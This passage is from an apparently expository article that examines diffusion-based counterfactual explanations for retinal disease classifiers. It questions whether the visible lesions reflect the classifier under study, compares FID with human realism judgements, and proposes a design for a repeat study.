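It is also unclear how the ophthalmologists' answers on mild disease were scored. The article describes the real DR photographs as showing mostly mild or moderate disease, although the classifier treats mild disease as healthy. Nobody graded the photographs used to make the counterfactuals, so we don't know how many looked ambiguous before editing.

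Even so, 78% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. The edits were supposed to reverse the diagnosis, and ophthalmologists could evidently see most of the intended changes and interpret them correctly in the selected images.

### Which classifier put the lesions there?

The preprint presents the method as a way to explain the plain classifier while using the robust classifier's better gradients. The article gives more space to patient education and medical training. Which network is responsible for a lesion matters little for those uses, but it matters a lot for auditing classifiers, which the article also suggests as a use for the images.

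When only the plain classifier guided the diffusion model, healthy photographs gained barely noticeable lesions. The robust classifier alone produced clear lesions, and combining the two classifiers worked almost as well. When the researchers varied the angle of the cone, healthy photographs showed no signs of disease at 1°, 5° and 15° but gained recognizable lesions at angles above 30°. Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the robust gradients play a significant role in producing diseased counterfactuals.

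So the visible lesions depend on a classifier other than the one under study. The plain classifier may rely on lesions but have a gradient too noisy to draw them, in which case the robust classifier only makes them visible. This is plausible because both classifiers learned from the same photographs. But the plain classifier may instead change its answer because of the faint part of the edit, and the lesions may reflect only what the robust classifier has learned. Augustin and colleagues point out that every direction inside the cone raises the plain classifier's score, at least for a small step. That helps to explain why the label changes, but it doesn't show that the lesions caused the change.

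Removing lesions was different, because the plain classifier was enough to turn diseased photographs into healthy ones, even with a narrow cone. This might mean that the classifier does rely on lesions, or the diffusion model may replace them with ordinary retina whenever it rebuilds a half-noised photograph, whatever the guidance. A run without any classifier would help distinguish these explanations, but the article doesn't report one.

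Väth and colleagues tested the same cone method on ImageNet photographs, and their control with a random classifier shows how much the robust gradient can contribute. They used other classifiers to check whether each image now belonged to the target class, with and without the robust gradient. The ranges below cover those classifiers.

| Classifier to be explained | Its own answer became the target | Others saw the target, with robust gradient | Others saw the target, without it | FID, with robust gradient |
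|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% | 1.18 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% | 1.16 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% | 0.94 |

Around a fifth of the random network's "explanations" moved towards the target class, as measured by the other classifiers. Nearly all of that change disappeared without the robust gradient. FID didn't reveal the problem, since the random network's images scored about as well as AlexNet's. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that doesn't change the studied classifier's prediction. The retinal study did this, which removes the most obvious failures, but an image can pass that check and still get its visible content from the robust classifier.

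The percentages come from everyday photographs and different networks, so they don't apply to retinal images, but they show that the method can add convincing content unrelated to the classifier it is supposed to explain. Kelly and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another, and their objection applies twice here, because both the diffusion model and the robust classifier come between the viewer and the plain classifier.

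Neither human test can detect this problem. If the plain classifier recognized DR by a colour tint from one clinic's camera, and the robust classifier added realistic haemorrhages, raters would accept the images as real photographs and ophthalmologists would grade them as diseased. The method would pass both tests even though its explanation was false. A counterfactual faithful to the plain classifier would change only the tint, and it would fail the grading test because the eye would still look healthy.

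The OCT scans may contain a real case of this conflict. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier could have learned to recognize disease by texture and ignore the thickness of the retina. If so, the unchanged thickness that revealed the counterfactuals as generated accurately reflected how the classifier works. It would instead be an artifact if the diffusion model was unable to redraw the layers. Changing only the thickness in real scans and checking the classifier's response would help distinguish between these explanations.

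### No automated score to compare

The article reports the classifiers' accuracy, their confidence and how often the label changed, but no FID or other automated realism score. It therefore can't show whether such a score would have detected the smoothing in the fundus photographs or the unchanged thickness in the scans.

Augustin and colleagues reported FID alongside human judgements for the original version of the method. They compared it with the sparse method and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method they adapted for counterfactuals. Twenty people judged whether each image was realistic and whether the changes were meaningful.

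| Method | FID | Judged realistic | Judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 17.6 | 34.7% | 62.0% |
| Sparse counterfactuals | 25.6 | 24.6% | 48.4% |
| Blended Diffusion | 27.9 | 52.2% | 38.7% |

The method with the worst FID produced the images that people most often found realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class. People also found the changes in these images the least meaningful, so a realistic image does not necessarily show a meaningful change. This is one of the few direct comparisons of FID with human judgments of counterfactual images, though it covers only three methods.

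### How to design a repeat

A repeat should use ophthalmologists from several hospitals who had no part in the project, with different people for the realism and grading tests. The evaluator should draw one random sample of perhaps 200 counterfactuals from everything the method produced and use it for both tests. The sample should include photographs the classifier got wrong. Counterfactuals that failed to flip the classifier's prediction should stay in the realism test, and the evaluator should report their grading results separately.

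In the realism test, each counterfactual should appear beside real photographs with the same stage of disease, at full clinical resolution and with no time limit. Some raters should see only images from the diffusion method, so that the sparse images can't influence what they look for. A few images with known subtle defects, such as a faint leftover lesion, would make better catch trials than the sparse images, which are too easy to spot.

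Each ophthalmologist should grade a mixture of originals, counterfactuals and other real photographs, but never two versions of the same eye. They should also mark the location and type of any lesions they see. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop in accuracy would be acceptable. To rule out a drop of 10 percentage points from 80%, they would need about 200 independent answers on each kind of image, and in practice perhaps twice as many because answers from the same person or about the same image are correlated. They should separately check whether the counterfactual still shows the same patient's eye, which is the subject of *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026).

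Automated scores should cover the same images. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) is a useful model because it reports FID and a distance based on radiological features alongside blind ratings by a radiologist. The radiologist often gave middling realism ratings to real mammograms too, and rated the counterfactuals only slightly lower. Without ratings of the real images, a reader might have blamed the method for limitations already in the source images. The retinal repeat should go further and test whether a score can identify the individual photographs that ophthalmologists reject.

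Testing faithfulness would require a separate experiment that uses the same original photographs and the same random noise in every condition. The researchers would generate images with no guidance, with each classifier alone, with both together, and with a random network in place of the plain classifier. They could then copy only the new lesions from a counterfactual into the original photograph. If the plain classifier's prediction changes, the lesions are enough to flip it. If the prediction changes only when they copy everything except the lesions, the explanation is misleading.

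Finally, they could run the two-classifier test proposed earlier for portraits, with a colour tint in place of the copyright tag. Both plain classifiers would share a diffusion model and a robust classifier, and ophthalmologists would judge from the counterfactuals whether the plain classifier behind them uses the tint.
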